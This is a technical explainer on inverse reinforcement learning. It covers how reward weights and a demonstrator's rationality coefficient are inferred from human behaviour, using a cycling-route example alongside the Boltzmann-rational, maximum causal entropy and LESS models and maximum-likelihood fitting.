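# Fitting reward weights and demonstrator rationality in inverse reinforcement learning from human behaviour

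## Inferring a reward function from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to infer what someone wants from what they do. From a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver took, the researcher estimates a reward function, which represents the person's preferences by assigning a number to each thing they could have done. The method is called inverse because it reverses the problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program is given a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

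The problem matters most when nobody can write the reward down in advance. Chess has an obvious reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that cleaning a table has no such obvious reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 measured quantities from recorded flights, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The largest published case that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

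### The decision problem

The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour is recorded. To infer what the demonstrator wants, a researcher first needs a model of their situation, and by far the most common is the Markov decision process (MDP). For a woman cycling to work, the states are the junctions she may reach, and the actions are the streets she can take from each. The transitions, $T(s'|s,a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Most streets lead where the map shows, but one may have a lift bridge that is sometimes up. The reward, $R(s,a)$, is a number for how good or bad it is in itself to take action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for each step of delay, so reward three steps away counts $\gamma^3$ times as much as reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present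 state and action, not on how she got there.

A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a sequence $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots$ of the states a person passed through and the action they took in each. It contains no rewards because nobody can observe them.

The reward for a single action is a poor guide to whether the action was wise, because a quick street may end at the foot of a hill. What counts is the action's value, which is its immediate reward plus the reward that follows. For someone who keeps to policy $\pi$ afterwards,

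$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s'), \qquad V^{\pi}(s') = \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a').$$

The sum averages the values of the places the action might lead, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the cyclist's reward is minus the minutes she spends, and set $\gamma$ to 1, which is harmless because the trip ends. The street to the bridge takes 3 minutes. The rest of the trip takes 7 minutes if the bridge is down, which has probability 0.8, and 17 minutes if it is up. The value of turning towards the bridge is therefore $-3 + 0.8(-7) + 0.2(-17) = -12$. A street that always gets her to work in 11 minutes is better, even though the bridge route takes only 10 minutes on most days.

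If she will make the best choice at every later step too, the average over her later actions gives way to a maximum:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a').$$

This is a form of the Bellman equation. An optimal policy takes, in each state, an action with the highest $Q^{*}$.

In principle the reward could be any table of numbers, one for each state and action, but a few weeks of cycling could never pin down so many. Researchers therefore usually build the reward from features, measurable properties of a state or action that the person may care about. With two features, travel time in minutes ($\phi_1$) and the number of busy crossings ($\phi_2$), the reward is

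$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{2} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a),$$

which is $w_1$ times the minutes plus $w_2$ times the crossings. The numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the reward weights. If $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=-2$, the cyclist will accept up to two extra minutes to avoid one busy crossing. Now there are two numbers to find, however large the town.

Real problems have the same structure. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) studied more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. Their MDP had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. They described every route by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Choosing the features is itself an assumption about what matters to the person. If the cyclist avoids a street because of a dog, and no feature records dogs, the fit can only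 attribute her detour to minutes and crossings.

### The inverse problem and its optimal demonstrator

The standard statement of the problem comes from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The researcher knows everything in the MDP except the reward, and also has the demonstrator's behaviour, either as a complete policy or, more realistically, as a finite set of trajectories. The behaviour is optimal. The task is to find a reward function that it optimises, which means a reward under which no alternative beats the action taken:

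$$Q^{*}(s,a_{\text{taken}}) \ge Q^{*}(s,a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ visited.}$$

Each choice thus becomes an inequality on the weights. Suppose that from one junction the cyclist can reach work by the main road, in 10 minutes with 3 busy crossings, or by back streets, in 14 minutes with 1. She takes the back streets. If that was optimal, then $14w_1 + w_2 \ge 10w_1 + 3w_2$, which simplifies to $w_2 \le 2w_1$. With $w_1$ fixed at −1, so that rewards are measured in minutes of her time, a busy crossing is at least as bad for her as two extra minutes of travel. Further choices narrow the range, but many rewards always remain, including the reward that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell chose among them by favouring rewards that most clearly separate the observed policy from the alternatives.

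On the second morning she takes the main road, which gives the opposite inequality, $w_2 \ge 2w_1$. Both inequalities hold only if one crossing matters exactly as much to her as two minutes of riding. On the third morning, half asleep, she turns into a street that is one minute longer than the street beside it and has one more busy crossing. This choice is optimal only if $w_1 + w_2 \ge 0$. The only weights that satisfy all three conditions are zero for both features, or positive numbers for both, which would mean that she enjoys long rides and busy crossings.

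That third choice has probability zero under every reward that penalizes minutes and crossings. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so this one zero makes the whole product zero, even if the record also contains hundreds of sensible choices.

People do behave like this cyclist. An optimal policy almost always picks a single action in each state, while different people in the same observed state typically make different choices, a difficulty Rawat and Rust call statistical degeneracy. Travel studies give some idea of how far people stray from the simplest optimum, such as the shortest or fastest route. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) tracked residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul by GPS for 8 to 13 weeks, and most did not choose the shortest path. In *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018),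 about 28% of real routes fully matched the fastest route, and about 38% matched it if a tenth of the route was allowed to differ. When Ziebart and colleagues predicted that taxi drivers would take the fastest route, the prediction matched at least 90% of the distance in only 43% of 7,403 test trips.

These figures need care, because a slower route is not necessarily a mistake. A driver who goes two minutes out of the way to avoid a hard left turn may be optimal for a reward that includes turns, and the purpose of IRL is to find such a reward. Asking the same person the same question twice is a cleaner test. *Ambiguity preferences for health* (2018) repeated choices between uncertain health outcomes, and subjects made their original choice again 76% of the time. By then the procedure had narrowed in on the point where each subject was nearly indifferent, so switching made little difference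 to them, and reversals would probably be rarer where one option was clearly better. Still, a model in which people always take the better option can't explain a reversal rate of about one in four, unless the options were exactly tied.

Some of this variation is error, and some comes from things the researcher did not record, such as rain or a sore knee. Ziebart and colleagues mention both sources, and note that often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The remedy in either case is to replace the optimal demonstrator with a demonstrator model, an assumed rule for how likely each action is given a reward function. The rule gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a single number, the rationality coefficient $\beta$, sets how strongly choices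 favour higher-valued actions. The cyclist's wrong turn is then unlikely but not impossible, so the rest of her record can still be used to infer her reward function.

Economists independently reached the same formulation, which they call dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper, Rust extended McFadden's statistical model of single choices to sequences of choices. The notation can mislead because economists often write $\beta$ for the discount factor, which machine-learning researchers write as $\gamma$.

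### A reward or a copy of the behaviour

Inferring a reward function would be unnecessary if a copy of the behaviour were enough. Behaviour cloning produces such a copy by training a model on recorded states and actions to predict the action from the state, much as one would train a program to label photographs. It requires no reward function, transition model or assumption about whether the person chose well. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list among its successes ALVINN, a neural network from 1989 that steered a vehicle, and a 1992 program that learned to fly in a flight simulator.

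A reward is usually far more compact than the policy it produces. In Pittsburgh, a driving policy needs an entry for each of 300,000 road segments, and each destination, such as the airport or the hospital, needs its own policy. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's reward weights do not depend on the destination, so they could learn one set of weights from thousands of trips to different places. Learning a reward also helps when data are scarce. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that IRL narrows the large class of possible policies to those that are at least nearly optimal for some reward in a small class.

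The stronger argument for inferring a reward function is that it can be reused in new situations. If the city closes the main road, a policy cloned from the cyclist still fits the old street plan, but someone who has the cyclist's reward weights can put the new map into the MDP and solve it again. Arora and Doshi add that much smaller changes can spoil a policy, such as a change in how unreliable the transitions are. According to Ng and Russell, the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Later work makes weaker claims about transfer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a reward can "in principle" transfer to an environment that works differently, but that demonstrations from one fixed environment leave part of the reward undetermined.

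Cloning also has a practical weakness when a machine acts on the copied policy. One early mistake can take the machine into a state that no demonstration covered, where its predictions are little better than guesses, and more mistakes follow. If the error at each step is of size $\varepsilon$ and the task lasts $T$ steps, the total loss can grow with $\varepsilon T^2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$. In IRL, the learner tries out its policy in the environment during training, so it encounters the consequences of its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues therefore count robustness to compounding errors among the benefits of IRL.

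Inferring a reward has two drawbacks compared with cloning behaviour. First, the usual IRL algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward, and Swamy and colleagues remark that this turns imitation into repeatedly solving a harder problem. Second, IRL needs a model of why the person acted as they did, which can be wrong, whereas cloning needs no such model. Cloning may well be the better choice when records are plentiful and future trips will resemble past ones. The case for inferring a reward rests on situations the records do not cover, and there the reward is only as good as the separation between what the person wanted and how imperfectly they pursued it.

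That split requires a researcher to fit two quantities, the reward weights and the amount of noise in the person's choices. This raises the questions of how to fit them to a record of behaviour, how to test the result on behaviour left out of the fit, and what happens to the weights when the demonstrator model is false. For example, if the cyclist takes the main road every day because she has never heard of the back streets, a researcher whose model assumes that she knows the whole map will conclude that busy crossings hardly bother her.

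## What the rationality coefficient means

The Boltzmann-rational model converts the values of a person's options into probabilities. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, the demonstrator takes that action with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))},$$

where $\beta$, the rationality coefficient, is normally zero or more. Machine-learning researchers call this function softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit.

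The cyclist chooses between the lift bridge, with a value of −12 in minutes, and the reliable street, with a value of −11. When $\beta=0$, every exponential equals 1, so she picks each route half the time. When $\beta=1$, she takes the reliable street with probability $e^{-11}/(e^{-11}+e^{-12})$, which is 73%. When $\beta=5$, that probability rises to 99.3%. As $\beta$ grows without limit, it approaches 100% and the demonstrator becomes optimal.

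Dividing the probability of action $a$ by that of action $b$ gives $\exp(\beta\,[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)])$, so only the difference in their values matters. Each extra minute multiplies the odds against a route by $e^{\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and 148 when $\beta=5$. Deviations therefore become exponentially rarer, at a fixed rate, as the value they lose increases. This is a substantive assumption about people. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists an alternative in which the expert acts rationally except for sparse deviations.

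### Which value goes into the formula

The value of a street depends on what the cyclist will do afterwards, which the formula doesn't specify. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used the optimal value $Q^*$, so their demonstrator may choose badly now but evaluates each action as if every later choice will be perfect. They described the coefficient as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. This version remains standard in Bayesian work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reserve the name "Boltzmann rationality" for it. They also call $\beta$ a temperature, which can confuse readers because a higher temperature usually means more noise, while a higher $\beta$ in their formula means less.

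A different approach, maximum causal entropy, comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Here later choices are as noisy as present ones, and the values take account of that. With $\beta$ written out, the soft Bellman equation is

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)\big).$$

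The log of the sum of exponentials replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation, and it approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. The resulting policy maximises expected reward plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of each choice. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one action is certain and $\log 2$, about 0.69, for a fair coin toss. "Causal" means that the entropy of each action is conditioned only on what the person has seen by then, not on future states.

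A two-step trip, adapted from an example in the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, shows how the two approaches differ. From one junction the cyclist can turn left onto a street that leads straight to work, or right towards a second junction, where two routes lead to work. All three trips take 10 minutes. Under softmax over $Q^*$ both turns have value −10, so she turns left half the time and uses each right-hand route a quarter of the time. Under the soft Bellman equation with $\beta=1$, having two routes at the second junction adds 0.69 to the value of turning right, so she turns right with probability two thirds and makes each of the three trips with probability one third.

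The difference affects the inferred reward. If the right-hand routes take half a minute longer and $\beta=1$, softmax over $Q^*$ gives a 38% chance of turning right, while the soft Bellman equation gives 55%. If the cyclist follows the soft Bellman model but a researcher assumes softmax over $Q^*$, the researcher will conclude that something on the right-hand streets is worth about 0.7 minutes to the cyclist, even though she cares only about time.

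A third version applies softmax to whole trajectories, so that the probability of a trip is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its total reward. Ziebart and colleagues used it for the Pittsburgh taxis. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) proves that this version is equivalent to the soft Bellman model when each action has only one possible result. The proof is short when $\gamma=1$. The log probability of each action is $\beta(Q^{\text{soft}}-V^{\text{soft}})$, where $Q^{\text{soft}}$ is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state. Adding these log probabilities along a trip cancels the intermediate soft values, leaving $\beta$ times the total reward minus a constant that depends only on the starting point.

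Ziebart and colleagues objected to softmax over $Q^*$ because routes then compete for probability only at the junction where they part. As a result, the best policy may not be the most probable one, and the return trip can have different probabilities from the outward trip. On the taxi data, the most likely route under their trajectory model matched at least 90% of the distance in 53% of test trips, against 50% for softmax over $Q^*$. The average log probability of a recorded route was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under softmax over $Q^*$, so the trajectory model gave a typical route nearly three times the probability. Some of this gain in log probability may come from fitting the trajectory model within a restricted class of reasonably good routes.

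The trajectory version goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. The usual extension multiplies the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probability of its chance events. At the lift bridge with $\beta=1$, the bridge has a weight of $0.8e^{-10}+0.2e^{-20}$ and the reliable street a weight of $e^{-11}$. The cyclist therefore takes the bridge with probability 69%, although it is a minute slower on average. Raising $\beta$ to 5 increases that probability to 99%. The formula treats a lucky crossing almost as something she can select, adding the log of its probability to $\beta$ times its reward. Gleave and Toyer show that this implies risk-seeking behaviour in general. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that people respond to events as they happen and cannot pick a trajectory in advance. They therefore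 model demonstrations action by action with soft values. In their equations, though, $\beta$ multiplies the values while the weight on entropy stays at 1, so their coefficient agrees with the one above only when $\beta=1$.

### Mistakes, private reasons or the cost of finding out

None of this explains why the cyclist takes the slower route on some mornings. In most machine-learning work, the noise represents error. For example, Gleave and Toyer write that the entropy bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as "random mistakes".

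Under this reading, the exponential form can be derived from the average size of a person's errors. Suppose a researcher knows only that someone's expected reward falls short of the best available by an amount $\varepsilon$, which is one way to formalise Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Many probability distributions are consistent with this shortfall. Under the principle of maximum entropy, due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, the researcher should choose the most spread-out one, because any other would build in knowledge the researcher lacks. The solution is the Boltzmann distribution, with a single $\beta$ for each $\varepsilon$. For two routes one minute apart, an average loss of half a minute corresponds to $\beta=0$, a loss of 0.27 minutes to $\beta=1$, and no loss to infinite $\beta$. A loss above half a minute requires a negative $\beta$, which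 describes someone who tends to pick the worse route. This argument justifies the formula as a cautious description, but it gives no evidence that people's errors follow an exponential curve.

Economists usually derive the same probabilities without assuming that the person makes errors. In Rust's model, the reward for each action is $R(s,a)+\epsilon(a)$, where the person sees the extra term $\epsilon(a)$ and the researcher does not. For the cyclist, this term might reflect a sore knee or a friend who lives by the bridge. The person always takes the action with the highest total. If the extra terms are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $\sigma$, the probability that an action has the highest total is exactly softmax, with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. For the cyclist, $\beta=1$ means that the extra terms have a standard deviation of about 1.3 minutes.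 Rawat and Rust show that the resulting values also satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and that the entropy bonus equals the average benefit of the terms the researcher can't see.

They also describe an account by the economists Matejka and McKay (2015) in which the person starts out unsure what the options are worth and finding out takes effort, which is measured using entropy. Someone who best balances this effort against the benefit of choosing well ends up choosing by softmax, at least in the simple case where the options look alike beforehand. The cyclist could study the bridge timetable every evening, but saving a minute now and then isn't worth the effort. Rawat and Rust caution that this result covers a single choice. In a sequence of choices, the cyclist would learn as she went, and the model would have to keep track of her beliefs.

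The distinction matters when someone acts on the result. Suppose $\beta=1$, so the cyclist crosses the bridge on 27% of mornings, and an app proposes to send her down the reliable street every day. If her bridge trips are mistakes, the app saves her an average of 0.27 minutes a trip. But if she crosses the bridge only when she has a private reason worth more than a minute, she is already making the best choice. A trip is then worth $\log(e^{-11}+e^{-12})$, or −10.69, to her on average when she can choose her route and −11 when she can't, so the app leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 0.31 minutes a trip. If she lacks information, the app should tell her which route is quicker that morning and let her choose.

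Rust's reading also makes better sense of the soft Bellman equation. If one route from a junction makes the whole trip 10 minutes and the other makes it 12, the soft value of reaching the junction with $\beta=1$ is −9.87, which is better than either route alone. That is reasonable for someone with private reasons, who can take the slower route on the days it suits her. Someone who merely slips would take the slower route 12% of the time and average 10.24 minutes, so having the second route would make her worse off. She should prefer a direct street that takes 10.1 minutes, but under the soft Bellman equation she usually heads for the junction. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. This objection is sound if the noise is error, because the entropy bonus is then a mathematical device that doesn't correspond to any benefit to the person.

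The name "rationality coefficient" therefore suggests that the noise is error. If it is, $\beta$ describes the person at a given task, and practice should raise it. If the noise comes from private reasons, $\beta$ also depends on what the researcher recorded, so adding the weather to the data could raise the cyclist's coefficient without any change in the cyclist. Her choices between the two routes cannot show which account is right, because all three can give the same probabilities. Other evidence might, such as whether she stops using the bridge after someone shows her the average times.

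### Near-duplicate options

Softmax can predict choices badly when two options are nearly identical, as a well-known puzzle about buses shows. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical apart from its colour. One would expect the commuter to drive as often as before and split the bus trips between the colours. Softmax instead gives each of the three options a probability of one third, because under the formula the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. In Rust's terms, the formula treats the commuter's private reasons for taking each bus as independent, although almost anything that attracts them to the red bus today would also attract them to the blue one.

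Many routes are near-duplicates of each other. In the two-step trip above, probabilities of one third each are plausible if the right-hand routes cross different parts of town. If they differ only in the last block, they are nearly the same option, like the red bus and the blue bus, and softmax over $Q^*$ gives the more sensible answer, with 50% for the left-hand street. It does so by luck, because it splits probability wherever the map forks, whether or not the routes resemble each other.

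Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a remedy for robots that learn from human movements, where every path has a continuum of slight variations. Their model, LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory $\xi$ by the amount of similar company it has:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}.$$

The similarity $s$ is highest for trajectories with identical features and falls as their features diverge. In the bus example, if the similarity is 1 between the two buses and 0 between a bus and the car, each bus's weight is halved, so the probabilities become 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

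In a test of the LESS model, 80 people recruited online saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path from start to goal. Three were excluded for failing an attention check. One group could choose between equally long paths to the left and right of the obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group had the same options plus two more equally long paths on the right. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did. A statistical test rejected the Boltzmann prediction ($p<0.05$) but not the LESS prediction ($p=0.4$).

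The second group contained only 37 people, 15 of whom went left. This is good evidence that the Boltzmann model predicted too low a share going left, but weak evidence that LESS is exactly right, because the data would also fit a model in which the added paths made people somewhat less likely to go left. Neither model predicted people's preference for one of the three right-hand paths, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to features they had not modelled, such as distance from the obstacle.

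Duplicates distort the inferred reward as well as the predicted behaviour. When a demonstrated path has many close neighbours, the Boltzmann model gives it a low probability even under the correct reward, so the researcher learns too little from it. A path with few neighbours has too much influence. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, Boltzmann and LESS, then inferred the reward with both. Whichever model had generated the data, inference with that same model put more probability on the true reward. LESS is therefore an improvement only to the extent that people do group similar options. It also needs a good measure of similarity, because two routes on opposite sides of town can count as duplicates if the only features are minutes and busy crossings.

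### Why a coefficient of 1 has no fixed meaning

The cyclist's $\beta=1$ was in units of one per minute. If the researcher measures the same trips in hours, the bridge and the reliable street differ by 1/60, and a coefficient of 1 gives the cyclist a 50.4% chance of taking the better route. In seconds they differ by 60, and the same coefficient makes her almost certain to take it. To describe the same behaviour, the researcher would need $\beta=60$ per hour or $\beta=1/60$ per second.

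Ghosal and colleagues note that many papers leave $\beta$ out of the formula, which sets it to 1. This does not affect predictions if the reward weights can take any size, because behaviour depends on the product of $\beta$ and the weights, so larger weights have the same effect as a larger $\beta$. Leaving $\beta$ out becomes an assumption about the person's rationality when something else fixes the scale of the reward, for instance when the researcher forces the weights to have length 1 or tells the person exactly what reward to pursue. Coefficients from two studies are comparable only if both used the same units of reward and the same version of the formula. A statement such as "she picks the faster route 73% of the time when it saves one minute" depends on neither.

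## Fitting reward weights by maximum likelihood

The likelihood of a set of reward weights is the probability that the demonstrator model, using those weights, gives to the choices a person actually made. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the weights that make this probability as high as possible. Since behaviour under the Boltzmann-rational model depends only on the product of $\beta$ and each weight, the search is really over the products $\theta_i = \beta w_i$. For recorded states and actions $(s_t,a_t)$,

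$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

Taking logs turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to differentiate. Dividing the sum by the number of choices and reversing its sign gives the negative log-likelihood. The probability of a whole trip also includes a factor $T(s'|s,a)$ for each step, such as the chance that the lift bridge was down. These factors don't depend on $\theta$, so a researcher who already knows the transitions can leave them out.

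### An example with three junctions

At each of three junctions, the cyclist can take route A, which is faster, or route B, which has fewer busy crossings. Let $w_t$ be the cost to her of a minute and $w_c$ the cost of a busy crossing, so that both are reward weights with the sign reversed. The log-odds of taking route A are then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(w_t \times \text{minutes saved} \;-\; w_c \times \text{extra crossings}).$$

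| Junction | Minutes saved by A | Extra busy crossings on A | Share of mornings she takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | no record yet |

At junction 1 the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the log of 4 is 1.386. At junction 2 the odds are even, and the log of 1 is 0. This gives two equations:

$$4\beta w_t - \beta w_c = 1.386, \qquad 2\beta w_t - \beta w_c = 0.$$

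Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $2\beta w_t = 1.386$, so $\beta w_t = 0.693$ and $\beta w_c = 1.386$. Dividing $\beta w_c$ by $\beta w_t$ cancels $\beta$ and gives $w_c/w_t = 2$, so a busy crossing lowers her reward as much as two extra minutes do. At junction 3 the log-odds are $5 \times 0.693 - 2 \times 1.386 = 0.693$, so the odds are 2 and the model predicts that she will take route A on two mornings in three.

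With more junctions than weights, the equations usually have no exact solution, and a computer has to climb towards the maximum. For a single choice with a linear reward, differentiating the log of the softmax formula gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = \phi(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a'|s)\,\phi(s,a'),$$

which is the features of the chosen option minus the average features the model expected. Suppose the record covers 100 mornings at each of the first two junctions, and the search starts with both products at zero. The model then predicts route A half the time, for a total of 300 minutes saved and 100 extra crossings. The cyclist actually saved 420 minutes and accepted 130 extra crossings. The gradient is therefore +120 for $\beta w_t$ and −30 for $\beta w_c$.

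The second number has a misleading sign. If each step is a thousandth of the gradient, $\beta w_c$ falls to −0.043 over the first three steps because she takes the route with more busy crossings. A negative value would mean that she enjoys them. Once $\beta w_t$ is large enough to account for those choices, $\beta w_c$ rises and eventually reaches 1.386. The early fall doesn't stop the search from reaching the maximum, because the log-likelihood of one-off choices is concave and so has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

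The search can fail when her recorded choices at each junction never vary. If she always took route A at junction 1 and route B at junction 2, the likelihood would keep rising as both products grew, for example with $\beta w_c$ held at three times $\beta w_t$. The usual remedy is a penalty on large values. For the Pittsburgh taxis, Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule that has much the same effect as penalising the absolute size of the weights.

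### Whole trips and matching features

On a longer trip, each turn also changes which streets come next. Let $F(s,a)$ be the expected feature totals from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi_\theta$ to the end of the trip. Let $F(s)$ be the average of $F(s,a)$ over actions, weighted by their probabilities under $\pi_\theta$. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation shows that the gradient of $\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ is $F(s,a)$ and the gradient of $\beta V^{\text{soft}}(s)$ is $F(s)$. Since $\log \pi_\theta(a|s) = \beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \beta V^{\text{soft}}(s)$, each choice contributes $F(s,a) - F(s)$ to the gradient of the log-likelihood.

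When $\gamma=1$ and each action has only one possible result, $F(s_t,a_t)$ is the features of that step plus $F(s_{t+1})$. Adding the contributions along the trip cancels every $F$ except the first:

$$\nabla_\theta \log L(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{observed totals}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{totals the model expects}}.$$

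If the results of actions are uncertain, some terms don't cancel on a single trip, but they average to zero over many trips. If $\gamma$ is below 1, both totals are discounted, and the terms cancel only if the log-likelihood also weights the log-probability of the choice at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$.

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the fitted policy has the same average feature values as the demonstrator. If the cyclist averaged 1.3 busy crossings per trip, the fitted policy also averages 1.3.

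A fitted model can match the totals without matching each choice. Suppose she takes route A at junction 3 on only 50 mornings in 100. After refitting to all three junctions, a crossing appears equivalent to 2.4 extra minutes, and the model predicts shares of 78%, 43% and 55%, against observed shares of 80%, 50% and 50%. The model reproduces her totals exactly, with 670 minutes saved and 230 extra crossings, but its predictions are wrong at every junction. Agreement on average features is no evidence that the model is right, because the fitting procedure guarantees it.

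If the true reward is linear in the features, a policy with the same expected features as the demonstrator also earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart and colleagues take this result from Abbeel and Ng (2004). Feature matching is therefore a sound basis for imitation even when the fitted weights are wrong, which they may be because different weights can explain the same behaviour. In practice, the demonstrator's feature averages come from a limited number of trips, but Ziebart and colleagues note that the bound on the resulting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

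### The same answer from maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues derived the likelihood from feature matching. Many policies match the demonstrator's average features, and some of them have strong preferences that have no basis in the features. For example, a policy might always turn left when two routes are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among these policies.

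In the causal version of this problem, Gleave and Toyer attach a price $\theta_i$ to the mismatch in each feature and look for the policy that maximises

$$H(\pi) + \sum_i \theta_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{total of feature } i\big] - \text{observed total of feature } i\Big),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy. For fixed prices the observed totals are constants, so what remains is to maximise entropy plus a reward that is linear in the features. That is the objective behind the soft Bellman equation, and its solution is the softmax policy with $\theta_i$ in the place of $\beta w_i$. The prices are therefore the reward weights, multiplied by $\beta$. The correct prices are those at which the features match, which is also the condition for maximum likelihood.

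If actions have uncertain results, the entropy must be causal to avoid the risk-seeking of the trajectory model. Gleave and Toyer attribute this risk-seeking to the trajectory model's inclusion of the entropy of the transitions. They give another reason for maximising entropy, which is that the resulting distribution minimises the expected log loss if an adversary chooses the true distribution from all those that match the features.

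### The algorithm

Listing every route to compute the expected totals is impractical, because a town with 20 successive junctions and three streets to choose from at each has about 3.5 billion routes. The maximum entropy algorithm instead computes the totals by making two passes over the map for each setting of the weights.

The backward pass starts at the destination and applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The values give the policy $\pi_\theta$. The forward pass puts probability 1 on the starting point and spreads it through the map, using

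$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} D_t(s)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a),$$

where $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. Adding up these probabilities over time gives the expected number of visits to each street, and multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected totals. The last step moves the weights by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha(\text{observed} - \text{expected})$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the cycle begins again.

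The two-step trip from the previous section illustrates both passes. All three routes take 10 minutes, so only crossings matter. Suppose the left-hand street has one busy crossing, the two right-hand routes have none and two, and the cyclist averages 0.6 crossings a trip. The penalty for a crossing, $\beta w_c$, starts at zero. The backward pass then gives the same policy as before, and the forward pass sends a third of the trips along each route, for an expected one crossing per trip. This is 0.4 more than the cyclist's average, so a step size of 0.5 raises the penalty to 0.2. In the next round, the expected number falls to 0.87. The penalty eventually converges to 0.64, where the expected number is 0.6 and the policy takes the crossing-free route 55% of the time.

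When outcomes are uncertain, the causal version averages their values before exponentiating. Ziebart and colleagues' original backward pass exponentiates first and then averages, so it overrates the lift bridge.

Both passes need the transitions, either from a map or from an earlier estimate, and repeating the passes every time the weights change takes a lot of computing time. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how engineers made this practical on a road network with 200 million states. They started the backward pass from the value of the single best route to the destination, which is already close to the solution and can be found quickly with a standard shortest-path algorithm. They also limited the soft calculation to the first $H$ steps and assumed the best route after that. When $H=1$ this is softmax over $Q^*$, and when $H$ has no limit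 it is the maximum entropy model. Lowering $H$ reduces computing time but changes the demonstrator model by assuming that later choices contain no noise.

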